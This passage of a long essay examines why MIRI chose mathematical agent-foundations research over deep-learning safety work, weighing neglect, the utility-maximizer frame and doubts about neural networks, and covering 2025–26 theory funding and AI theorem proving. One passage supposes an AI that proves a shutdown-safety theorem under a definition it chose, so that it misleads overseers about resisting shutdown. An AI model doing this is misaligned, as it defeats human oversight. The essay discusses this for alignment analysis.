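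Wentworth explains this mainly by selection. Suppose Alice and Bob each get a few months' funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them. He produces small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying. Even if nobody is mistaken about what matters, the field will fill with people like Bob as long as funders can see progress more easily than they can see its value.

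Companies choose among theories of safety in a similar way. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to general AI and consults two experts. One thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. The other's view leaves some room for racing, so the company adopts that view.

Wentworth thought that individual researchers also avoid the hard problems. In his example, a newcomer called Carol asks how to check an AI without relying on accurate sensors, sees no way to start, and turns within seconds to something easier. She then justifies the switch, for instance by saying that her work will help with the next generation of AI, which can solve the harder problem. Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He thought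 physicists could usually see a way into the hard problems once they understood them, and he had met people like this at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

The selection model explains how a field could neglect its hardest problems, but it doesn't establish that more people should work on them. Alice was right that she was making no progress. Cotton-Barratt had pointed out that some problems are neglected because effort on them achieves nothing, and Wentworth concedes that under his model the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. So his case depends on some people being able to make progress where Alice could not. His evidence that such people exist was mostly his own impressions of physicists. He also relied on earlier arguments that existing research misses the hard part. For example, Soares had argued that a system's abilities would at some point generalise very widely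 while its good behaviour would not, and that current research neglected this problem.

One reviewer of the essay wrote that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was researchers correctly prioritising problems by tractability. The reviewer also thought Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Another reader, Leo Gao, observed that most work in many fields is poor, but a few people still do good work.

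Some theorists disliked the essay too. One of ILIAD's organisers believed that mathematical work on alignment was neglected, tractable and important, but could also imagine many futures in which theory came too late and prosaic alignment worked. The organiser also feared that dismissing everybody else's research would make theory harder to promote. A commenter in that discussion made the neglect argument without insulting other researchers. The commenter considered empirical safety research valuable, but thought so many people now did it that one more would add much less there than in theory.

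A theorist whom MIRI had once paid partly blamed MIRI for the neglect. When MIRI declared defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. The theorist also thought MIRI had engaged too little with learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, which are large academic fields. If agent foundations can draw on these fields, counting only the people who call themselves agent foundations researchers makes its questions look more neglected than they are.

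### Ngo's case for science over engineering

Ngo goes further than Wentworth in defending agent foundations. He considers it the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at scientific progress, by which he means new concepts that replace an old way of seeing a subject. He thinks some research on the inner workings of neural networks could lead to a scientific revolution too, but that this research is hard to separate from work that mainly makes AI more capable. Ngo works on agent foundations and admits that readers could suspect him of promoting his own field. He was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety.

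People can invent a plausible story about how almost any engineering project will help, but nobody can predict its effects on something as large as the arrival of superhuman AI. Scientific theories, however, have sometimes held far beyond the cases that inspired them. For this reason, rather than because of headcounts, Ngo thinks a good theory of agents is more likely to help than a method that works on this year's models.

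Ngo also blames Open Philanthropy for keeping theoretical work small. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. Daniel Dewey had counted AI researchers' lack of interest in MIRI's theory against it, and Ngo thinks he was deferring to the taste of people who did not yet take general AI seriously. That is a fair criticism of judging research by its popularity, but Dewey also had other reasons to doubt the theory.

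An early contributor to agent foundations, whom a well-known paper on cooperation between programs credits with its main result, did not think the work had much connection to the AI systems now being built. This person considered it "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. The reply is one of the most telling because someone who enjoyed the work so much had little motive to understate its use.

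Another commenter doubted that intelligence was simple enough for theories like those of physics, and expected any such theory to depend on absurdly simplified assumptions. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. A subject that nobody understands looks messy whether or not it is, so intelligence may turn out to be simpler than it looks. But people could also have made Ngo's argument about subjects that did turn out to be messy, and Ngo granted that there are some.

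Others argued that engineering has to come first. One said that steam engines ran for more than a century before anyone had a science of thermodynamics. Someone replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat, so science and engineering had advanced together. But Black worked by measuring real substances, so his example is a poor match for a theory about agents nobody has built.

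Like Hendrycks and Woodside, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* had cited deep learning's history of trial and error as a reason to expect alignment to progress the same way. Ngo accepts that Christiano was right to predict that general AI would come without new ideas about intelligence, since developers have come much closer to it without any. But he denies that the prediction settles how to make such AI safe. Even if engineers could build a network without understanding intelligence, researchers could still use such an understanding to align it. Ngo now hopes to do this with agent foundations.

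### What the theory has produced

The theory has produced mathematical results. In one, two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, after reading each other's code. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and otherwise betrays it. Let C be the statement that both cooperate. If C has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so C will be true. The programs can prove this conditional themselves. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if C is provable, then C" can also prove C, so given enough time to search, both programs find the proof and cooperate. The same theorem had earlier blocked an agent from trusting its successor.

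The logician Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent and sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define its own truth. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Christiano and colleagues, shows that such a language can still describe its own probabilities almost perfectly. If it gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, it can assign probability 1 to the statement that the sentence's probability lies between a and b. Ngo reports that a professor of logic told him this result belonged in every textbook.

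A MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" for its time, because its ideas had become basic to how AI researchers discuss agency. But influencing a discussion is a much weaker achievement than building the tools MIRI had hoped for. Even Ngo says nobody has yet built on some of the deepest results in a way that makes their depth obvious. The theory's defenders cite theorems and concepts, but no cases where somebody used them to predict or change what a trained network does.

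Other mathematical theories have got closer to real networks. Timaeus studies them with singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its errors. Simplex uses computational mechanics, which describes what an ideal predictor has to remember. McAleese counted ten people at the two groups and classed both under interpretability. A commenter on Ngo's essays saw real progress in these theories and in work on causal models of agents, but didn't think any of it was ready for use in building AI. Ngo replied that none of it was prosaic alignment and that some of it counted as agent foundations. So whether anybody has applied "the theory" depends partly on which theory you mean. The work on idealised reasoning that MIRI defended in 2015 still has practical uses that are mostly promised and not yet shown.

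### Money for other kinds of theory

By 2025 governments were paying for theoretical safety research that academics had mostly neglected. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project that July with more than £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the previous year.

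According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total later rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the topics from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, then computational complexity, economics and game theory, and probabilistic methods. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are using the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI, including what an AI system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might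 make it easier to predict what a network will learn. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them.

The division-of-labour argument predicted what academics would do without being asked, and few had chosen to work on alignment theory. But hundreds applied when they were offered funding. A safety group with money could therefore have paid academics to work on theory instead of doing all of it itself, at least where it could describe the problem clearly enough to advertise it. This funding may not last, as UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public funder, also supports experts in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification, according to its *Funded projects*.

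A much larger grant followed in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, helped to found a nonprofit called Resolution in June, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $160 million to it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive calls this its biggest grant for technical AI safety so far. The commitment is more than 40 times the three-year grant that MIRI received in 2017.

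Resolution argues that the companies' experiments are unlikely to make people confident, before anyone trains a superhuman AI, that things will go well. It plans both theory and experiments, so only part of the money is for theory, and its theory is not just a continuation of MIRI's. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Irving told Tom Reed that theory was dramatically underexplored because companies had kept succeeding by tinkering. Soares and Fallenstein had warned of something similar in 2014.

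Irving also expects less of a theory than MIRI does. He thinks a proof that one family of algorithms works while another fails at a particular obstacle would be useful, even without a complete proof of safety. A company could act on such a result without first changing its whole approach to AI.

### When machines can prove the theorems

By late 2026 AI systems had proved major conjectures that had been open for decades. This undermines one assumption behind the case for theory, that people who can prove hard theorems are scarce. MIRI had chosen its researchers for their mathematical ability. If any company or university can now get proofs from a machine, that ability no longer gives a safety group much of an advantage.

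Irving thinks theoretical work may be unusually easy to automate with the new tools, because AI models can suggest conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. Resolution makes the stronger claim that "theory unlocks higher automation". A computer can check every step of a formal proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but there is no comparable way to check whether an experiment on today's AI is informative about future AI.

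Automation also bears on the lack of time that led MIRI to give up. In the earlier illustration, a theory takes 20 successive steps of a year each. If researchers spend five months of each step working out what to prove and seven months proving it, machines that reduce the seven months to almost nothing would shorten the total from 20 years to a little over eight. To shorten it further, machines would also have to help find the right questions. But AI developers can use the same machines, which may bring dangerous AI sooner.

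How much automation helps therefore depends on how much of the work was proof. The Löbian obstacle was already a precise mathematical problem, but Soares's diamond problem was still too vague for anyone to know which theorem would help. An AI mathematician needs a statement to work on, and MIRI had none for the problems that mattered most to it.

Making proofs easier to produce could even make this worse. Ngo notes that reinforcement learning theorists long concentrated on toy cases in which a learner can list every situation in a table, because these were easier to prove things about. Wentworth's model of selection suggests a similar problem. If a machine can prove a hundred theorems about a simplified problem in a week, Bob's results will look better than ever, and Alice will still have nothing to show. On this view, the field in 2026 is short of people who can tell which theorems would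 matter for a real system.

MIRI's filter against delegation, which reserved for people the problems they could not safely leave to an AI, is now getting its first practical test. Proof checkers remove part of the worry about deception, since nobody has to trust the author of a proof that a computer has verified. But if an AI proves that a design never resists shutdown, the checker can confirm only that this follows from the definitions, not that "resists" covers talking the operator out of pressing the button. An AI that could choose the definition could therefore mislead people with a valid proof.

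People can therefore delegate the proof much more safely than the wording of the theorem. If Irving is right that models will also propose the conjectures, researchers will have to decide how far to trust them with that, and the filter will still apply there.

Others distrust the plan of handing alignment to machines. Wentworth says that people flinch from the harder problems and then make excuses, one of which is the hope that near-term AI will solve them. Ngo counts building automated alignment researchers among the field's continuing mistakes, because it so closely resembles work on making AI more capable. Soares and Yudkowsky don't think even people should attempt alignment at their present level of ability. According to MIRI, both would prefer that humanity enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the smarter people who result.

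Resolution is betting that these critics are wrong, but acknowledges that all its research bets could fail. Irving thinks some failures would still be useful. For example, a proof that a popular approach to alignment faces a fundamental obstacle could give developers a reason to slow down.

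## What drove the early choice of theory

There are three main explanations for why early safety researchers chose theory. They may have chosen it because others neglected it and it suited their skills. They may have pictured advanced AI as a utility maximizer, which made goals, inference and choice look like the central questions. Or they may have thought that deep learning would not lead to advanced AI, or that nobody could make it safe if it did.

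All of these fit a mathematician proving theorems about ideal agents in 2014. They differ in what should have happened as circumstances changed:

| Source of the choice | What researchers should have done | What should have changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect and comparative advantage | Dropped problems they liked once others took them up | More or fewer people working on a problem |
| The utility-maximizer frame | Studied goals, inference and choice, whoever else was doing so | A different picture of what advanced AI would be like |
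| Doubt that deep learning would lead to advanced AI | Ignored neural networks | Rapid progress in neural networks |
| Doubt that anyone could make deep learning safe | Looked for another way to build AI | A convincing way to align a network |

Most of the evidence comes from what people wrote for donors, recruits and critics, so it shows the reasons they were willing to give in public. MIRI's actions are more informative in cases where its stated reasons favored different choices.

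### What crowding ruled out

Neglect had some influence on what MIRI did. The 2014 agenda left out program verification, which MIRI otherwise favoured, mainly because others were already working on it. In 2013 MIRI had given up strategy research and community-building partly for the same reason.

But neither decision moved MIRI from practical work to theory. Program verification is itself mathematical, and moving from strategy to technical research doesn't settle what kind of technical research to do. Better evidence would be a practical problem that MIRI wanted to work on but left to academics because they were already doing enough on it. In 2018, Soares said he wasn't pursuing robustness, the obvious candidate, because the systems would stay opaque. In 2015, the question he started with had already excluded deep learning before he applied any filter.

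The filter was also easy to pass, because people could disagree about whether existing work addressed the problem. When Steinhardt recalled programs that inferred what drivers wanted, Yudkowsky didn't think they counted. A similar disagreement arose in December 2021 in the comments on *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021), a post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. A critic asked whether Bensinger had never heard of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot helps a person pursue a goal that it has to learn by watching them. Bensinger answered that there were likelier explanations, such as that he knew the work but didn't consider it a large advance, or that he thought alignment deserved a major effort by the whole of civilisation. Someone who reasons this way can go on calling a problem neglected after many people have started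 working on it. That may be a fair judgement of their progress, but it makes the filter less sensitive to how many people are working on the problem.

### An almost empty field in deep learning

Neglect gave no reason to prefer theory between 2013 and 2015, because almost nobody was working on the safety of deep learning either. The paper that named adversarial examples appeared only in 2013. If five people had been working on agent foundations and five on making neural networks safe, one more recruit would have enlarged either group by 20%.

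A defender of the division of labour can reply that the choice should depend on how many people would work on each problem later. Suppose that by the time advanced AI arrives, theory will have received 100 person-years of work and robustness 10,000. If the two are equally important and tractable, and returns are logarithmic, an extra person-year of theory is worth a hundred times as much as one of robustness. The forecast that many researchers would join later was correct for robustness, which eventually attracted thousands of papers.

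The argument is much less convincing for other safety problems in deep learning. In 2014, companies had to keep their image classifiers from failing on ordinary photographs, but they had little reason to study how people could oversee a system whose work they couldn't check. When Amodei and colleagues surveyed the literature in 2016, they found much less work on reward hacking than on handling unfamiliar inputs. If oversight and reward hacking were also going to receive only 100 person-years each, the forecast gave a researcher guided by neglect alone no reason to choose theory over them.

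Comparative advantage favoured theory for the people MIRI employed, since a logician with no experience of training networks would probably have contributed more by proving theorems. But MIRI had chosen them for their mathematical ability, so this explains why individual researchers stayed with theory better than it explains why MIRI built its programme around theory.

Tractability was another reason for theory. Muehlhauser said there were no designs for human-level AI to test, but this reason depended partly on his assumption that existing neural networks were not an early version of such a design.

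That view was more defensible at the time than it may seem now. In 2008, recognising handwritten digits was among the more impressive things a neural network could do, and most people interested in general AI expected other methods to matter more. Even in 2014, a reasonable researcher could doubt that networks would go much further, though the possibility was well known. MIRI reported in 2015 that everyone was asking about Google and neural networks, so it had at least considered the objection when it defended its programme.

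### Why Christiano and Dewey chose differently

Christiano was unusually well qualified to work on the theory. He was the first author of the 2013 result on how a formal language can describe its own probabilities, and *What just happened?* credits him with several papers in agent foundations. Yet he turned to prosaic alignment, when neglect and comparative advantage alone should have kept him working on the theory.

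*Why AI risk might be solved without additional* summarises how he later defended that choice. He thought that even if no clean solution existed, the messier problem that remained might break down into a long list of relatively easy tasks. These would require a more concerted effort, but not necessarily a new theory of intelligence. He still thought that finding out that the problem was impossible would help people coordinate.

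MIRI was more pessimistic than Christiano about both alignment and coordination. It thought the existing arguments for danger were already compelling, so if these had not persuaded people to coordinate, there was less reason to expect better ones to succeed. Christiano thought the existing arguments were not very compelling, so better ones could still change minds. They disagreed about how hard alignment is and how people respond to evidence, and neither depends on how many people work on theory.

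Christiano's choice of prosaic alignment was consistent with the argument from neglect, since hardly anyone was working on it. But at least one other approach was also neglected, and he chose between them based on his view of deep learning.

He also kept the idea of a powerful system that pursues a goal too well, as his example of the profit-maximizing company shows. So the utility-maximizer frame alone wasn't enough to make someone choose agent foundations, and the version of the frame a researcher held also mattered.

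*Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* describes a strong version of the utility-centric view in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where most of the discussion of risk is about an AI that has certain goals from the moment it is turned on and pursues them ruthlessly. Bostrom also considers other dangers, including wireheading, in which a system trained by reward takes control of the reward itself. But modern networks don't come with an explicit utility function. Developers train them to reduce a loss function, and a network trained this way need not adopt "reduce the loss" as its goal.

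A commenter on the essay separated two claims that people often confuse. One is that a sufficiently powerful agent will behave approximately as if it were maximising expected utility. The other is that an AI will contain an explicit utility function from the start and always maximise it. Only the second implies that the designers' main task is to choose that function. Someone who believes only the first can worry just as much about a neural network, because training might gradually turn it into such an agent. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a later paper connected with MIRI, argued that deep learning could produce systems that search for ways to achieve goals of their own, which gives people who hold the frame a reason to study how networks learn.

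Even the weaker claim is disputed. The mathematical arguments for it usually assume that an agent cares about future states of the world. Without some such restriction, you can describe even a rock as maximising the utility of behaving like a rock, so the description doesn't rule out any behaviour. A person may also refuse to lie even when lying would serve a long-term goal and nobody would find out. Defenders of the claim answer that people want powerful AI because they can specify an outcome without knowing how to reach it, so useful systems will have to care about outcomes, though an AI could also care about how it achieves them.

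Soares and Christiano both worried about optimisation, but they imagined developers giving the system its goal in different ways. In Soares's diamond problem, the programmers have to write the goal themselves, so it fits the stronger version better. Christiano asked how to train a system when nobody can write down the right reward, which leads towards human feedback and oversight.

Dewey accepted that agent design was more neglected than other alignment work, but he still preferred an approach based on learning. This suggests that the neglect of theory was not the main point in dispute between MIRI and its critics.

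### How MIRI responded as the field changed

MIRI's change of direction in 2013 is the one that neglect explains best. After that, changes in crowding explain much less.

In May 2016, MIRI assigned half its research team to machine learning, citing recent progress in deep learning. Other safety researchers were also beginning to enter the area, so a group mainly trying to avoid crowded areas would have had little reason to start then, although the area was still small enough for MIRI to regard it as neglected.

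Yudkowsky counted empirical research as useful work. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he answered people who said that advanced AI was too distant for productive safety research. As examples of problems researchers could already work on, he listed MIRI's original agenda, its machine learning agenda and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He was arguing that the problems were tractable, so we can't infer from the list which he thought most important. But it is evidence against the idea that MIRI's leaders thought practical work should be left entirely to people outside the safety field.

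By the time MIRI reduced its work on the machine learning agenda, more people were entering the area. This is consistent with the division-of-labour argument, but staffing and tractability explain the reduction better. MIRI's next large project was to search for an alternative to gradient descent.

That sequence helps to separate the two doubts about deep learning. If MIRI had doubted only that neural networks would become powerful, it should have studied them more as they improved, which it did briefly in 2016. But its later search for a replacement makes more sense if it thought networks might become powerful while remaining too opaque to align. By 2018 MIRI was clearly basing at least part of its research on this second doubt, since Soares said so when he announced the project.

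In 2024 MIRI turned from theory to communication and policy. Neglect can't explain why it gave up theory, which was as neglected as before. Its new work may have been neglected too. Communication and policy were growing quickly, but MIRI could reasonably say that few organisations were calling for governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

### What MIRI's staff and critics said later

In the 2021 exchange under Bensinger's post, the critic wrote that MIRI had bet heavily against neural networks and lost. Bensinger replied that this was "straightforwardly true in two different ways".

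Bensinger explained first that Yudkowsky had not predicted how important neural networks would become. Yudkowsky had expected milestones such as solving Go to come from methods that were neither neural networks nor traditional symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Second, Bensinger said that MIRI didn't think existing deep learning was alignable, so it had tried to develop approaches that were. MIRI thought this would probably fail, but that the possible benefit was large enough to justify trying.

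Yudkowsky was wrong about neural networks, which reached the milestones. The bet on finding a method that was easier to align had also failed by 2021, but this did not show that deep learning was safe. Bensinger remained as pessimistic as before about aligning neural networks.

The critic thought an AI's important properties come mostly from its data and training environment, so the choice of architecture matters less than MIRI supposed. On this view, a system trained only on Atari games would pose little danger, but one trained on the internet might be very dangerous. Researchers could test AIs inside simulations and try to reproduce the mechanisms behind human empathy and altruism.

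Bensinger replied that people could probably achieve almost any practical goal in computer science with enough time, including reliably aligning neural networks, but he doubted they would have enough. He thought the urgent problem was to align an AI well enough for a limited task that would prevent anyone else from destroying the world. Working out how to use AI to create an excellent future could wait until that danger had passed, and he expected research on human empathy to help mainly with this later problem. MIRI's doubt about deep learning was therefore partly about how much time was available, and saying that MIRI thought deep learning was impossible to align would overstate his view.

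This is good evidence because Bensinger admitted a mistaken prediction by his own organisation's chief theorist. But he had an interest in presenting the rest as a reasonable bet that happened to fail. He also wrote after AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go players and GPT-3 had appeared, when it was obvious which predictions needed explaining. His account of the search for alignable methods fits MIRI's programme from 2017 to 2020 better than its 2014 agenda, so MIRI may not have held this view in the same form when it chose its first six topics.

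In late 2021, a commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* offered a less flattering explanation. The commenter thought some of the first people to work on alignment had followed their "own nerd-sniping", meaning they were drawn to puzzles that fascinated them, and that they kept dismissing other people's work after they stopped making progress themselves. The commenter wanted MIRI's core team to try solving alignment with neural networks, and later added that the criticism expressed personal impressions and frustrations.

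Taste probably played some part, since people who enjoy mathematical logic are more likely to study the Löbian obstacle. But its influence is hard to separate from that of the utility-maximizer frame, because someone may find a problem fascinating for the same reason they think it important. MIRI started engineering projects in 2017, which suggests that its leaders were not simply protecting a favourite kind of mathematics. The projects still reflected their preference for systems that people could understand from the beginning.

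Safety researchers often described their strategy as advancing alignment more than capabilities, but Ngo thought in *What just happened?* (2026) that this had not been very "action-guiding" for MIRI. He cited Soares's 2015 question about what would remain unsolved if the challenge were easier, and a 2018 dialogue in which Yudkowsky's stand-in repeatedly warned against directly linking MIRI's research to its applications. Ngo had the impression that the strategy started as a background consideration and became more important as effective altruists joined the field and justified research by its expected consequences.

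Ngo wasn't discussing neglect, so his remark is only indirect evidence about the division-of-labour argument. Both arguments, however, depend on how the world would differ if a researcher did one thing instead of another, and a group that begins with what it doesn't understand may give little weight to either. MIRI's documents partly support Ngo's account. The 2014 agenda did require its tools to help alignment in particular, but the lists of filters no longer included that requirement by the following March.

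He also said that, as he understood it, MIRI used its pessimism about prosaic alignment to justify trying to build general AI itself, based on agent foundations. If that was the plan, the division of labour looks much less useful, because academics would have been making neural networks robust while MIRI developed a system that might not contain any. Unless the academics' methods carried over, somebody would still have had to make MIRI's system robust. But in 2015 Soares had said that the theory should help regardless of the AI's architecture, and we can't tell from an outsider's recollection which aim mattered more to MIRI at the time.

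Ngo has reasons to remember the period this way. He now works on agent foundations, and his essays criticise researchers who used arguments about marginal impact to justify building more capable AI at the leading companies. An early MIRI that pursued understanding for its own sake makes a useful contrast with those researchers. But he cites documents from 2015 and 2018, so readers can check his interpretation against them.

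### Was Yudkowsky agnostic about deep learning?

The question became contentious in late 2025 in the comments on MIRI's appeal for donations. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic, quoted Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence. Collier wrote that Yudkowsky had been sceptical of neural networks for years, as mainstream researchers had been in 2008, and had since admitted that this was a mistake. She complained that MIRI had drawn the same conclusions about deep learning as about the very different systems Yudkowsky once imagined.

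Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that Yudkowsky had always been "fairly agnostic" about how people would build advanced AI. Yudkowsky had guesses about which methods would work, some of them wrong, but the danger did not depend on them. Sabien compared this to playing against a chess program, where you can be confident that the program will win even if you can't predict its moves. Bouchard replied that a claim as strong as near-certain extinction had to depend on how the technology worked, particularly how closely deep learning resembled human thought.

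Bouchard also said that Yudkowsky had favoured symbolic AI over deep learning as late as 2015 or 2016. Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that traditional symbolic systems would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. On 18 January 2026, after finding the old Facebook comments, Bouchard added a note that the recollections were wrong on important details and that readers should treat them as unreliable. They are therefore poor evidence that Yudkowsky favoured symbolic AI. Bensinger's account is more plausible, since "not deep learning" also includes methods such as probabilistic programming and evolutionary search.

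Yudkowsky may still have had a view of neural networks, despite the correction. Bensinger had said in 2021 that Yudkowsky underestimated them, and Collier reported that Yudkowsky had admitted this. Sabien's account can also be true, because someone can expect one method to succeed while believing that every method would be dangerous.

Sabien said that architecture might matter if a particular one made reliable alignment possible at all. For the choice of research, this exception matters more than the agnosticism about architecture. Somebody arguing that advanced AI is dangerous may be able to ignore the architecture, but if one way of building AI offers a much better chance of alignment, researchers have a strong reason to work on it. MIRI later tried to find such a method.

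Both participants had an interest in the outcome. Sabien worked for the organisation asking for money, and Bouchard was arguing that donors should give elsewhere. Sabien also said he couldn't speak authoritatively for Yudkowsky. They were discussing beliefs from about ten years earlier, and deep learning had since made old remarks about it look more significant. A post from 2008 is better evidence than either person's memory, but it is weak evidence of how firmly Yudkowsky held the same view in 2014.

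### A frame that suggests problems and a filter that removes them

These explanations can work together. Researchers can draw problems from the utility-maximizer frame, choose which systems to study them in based partly on their view of deep learning, and then use neglect to rule out problems that others are already solving. Soares's 2015 essay followed nearly this order.

MIRI's view of deep learning seems to have influenced its choice of agent foundations more than the "uncrowded" filter did. Without the filter, MIRI might have added program verification to its agenda, but it would still have been doing mathematics. If it had kept the filter but shared Christiano's view of deep learning, it could have chosen oversight or reward hacking instead of agent foundations, since those problems were also neglected.

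The evidence suggests that MIRI chose theory mainly because of the frame and a low opinion of deep learning as a foundation. Neglect had a smaller influence. It helped move MIRI towards technical research in 2013 and led it to exclude at least one mathematical subject the next year. The evidence for the low opinion of deep learning is stronger from 2017 onwards than for 2014, when MIRI said it took no position on what advanced AI would look like. The frame may have been the main reason at first, with the objection to deep learning becoming explicit only as networks improved.

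Neglect mattered more to funders. A funder has to ask what would happen without the money, so a lack of other supporters can change the decision even when the funder doubts the research, as Dewey did.

In 2025, Sabien told donors that money given to MIRI would support experiments with "a lean toward the sorts of things that no one else is trying". When asked how MIRI divided its budget, he said that it essentially asked whether a project was worth doing and then looked for the resources. He added that projects had a chance only when somebody with a clear and ambitious vision took charge. This is one employee's description of a much later MIRI, but it resembles the earlier pattern, in which neglect helped justify the work to donors while the researchers started from the problems they thought needed solving.
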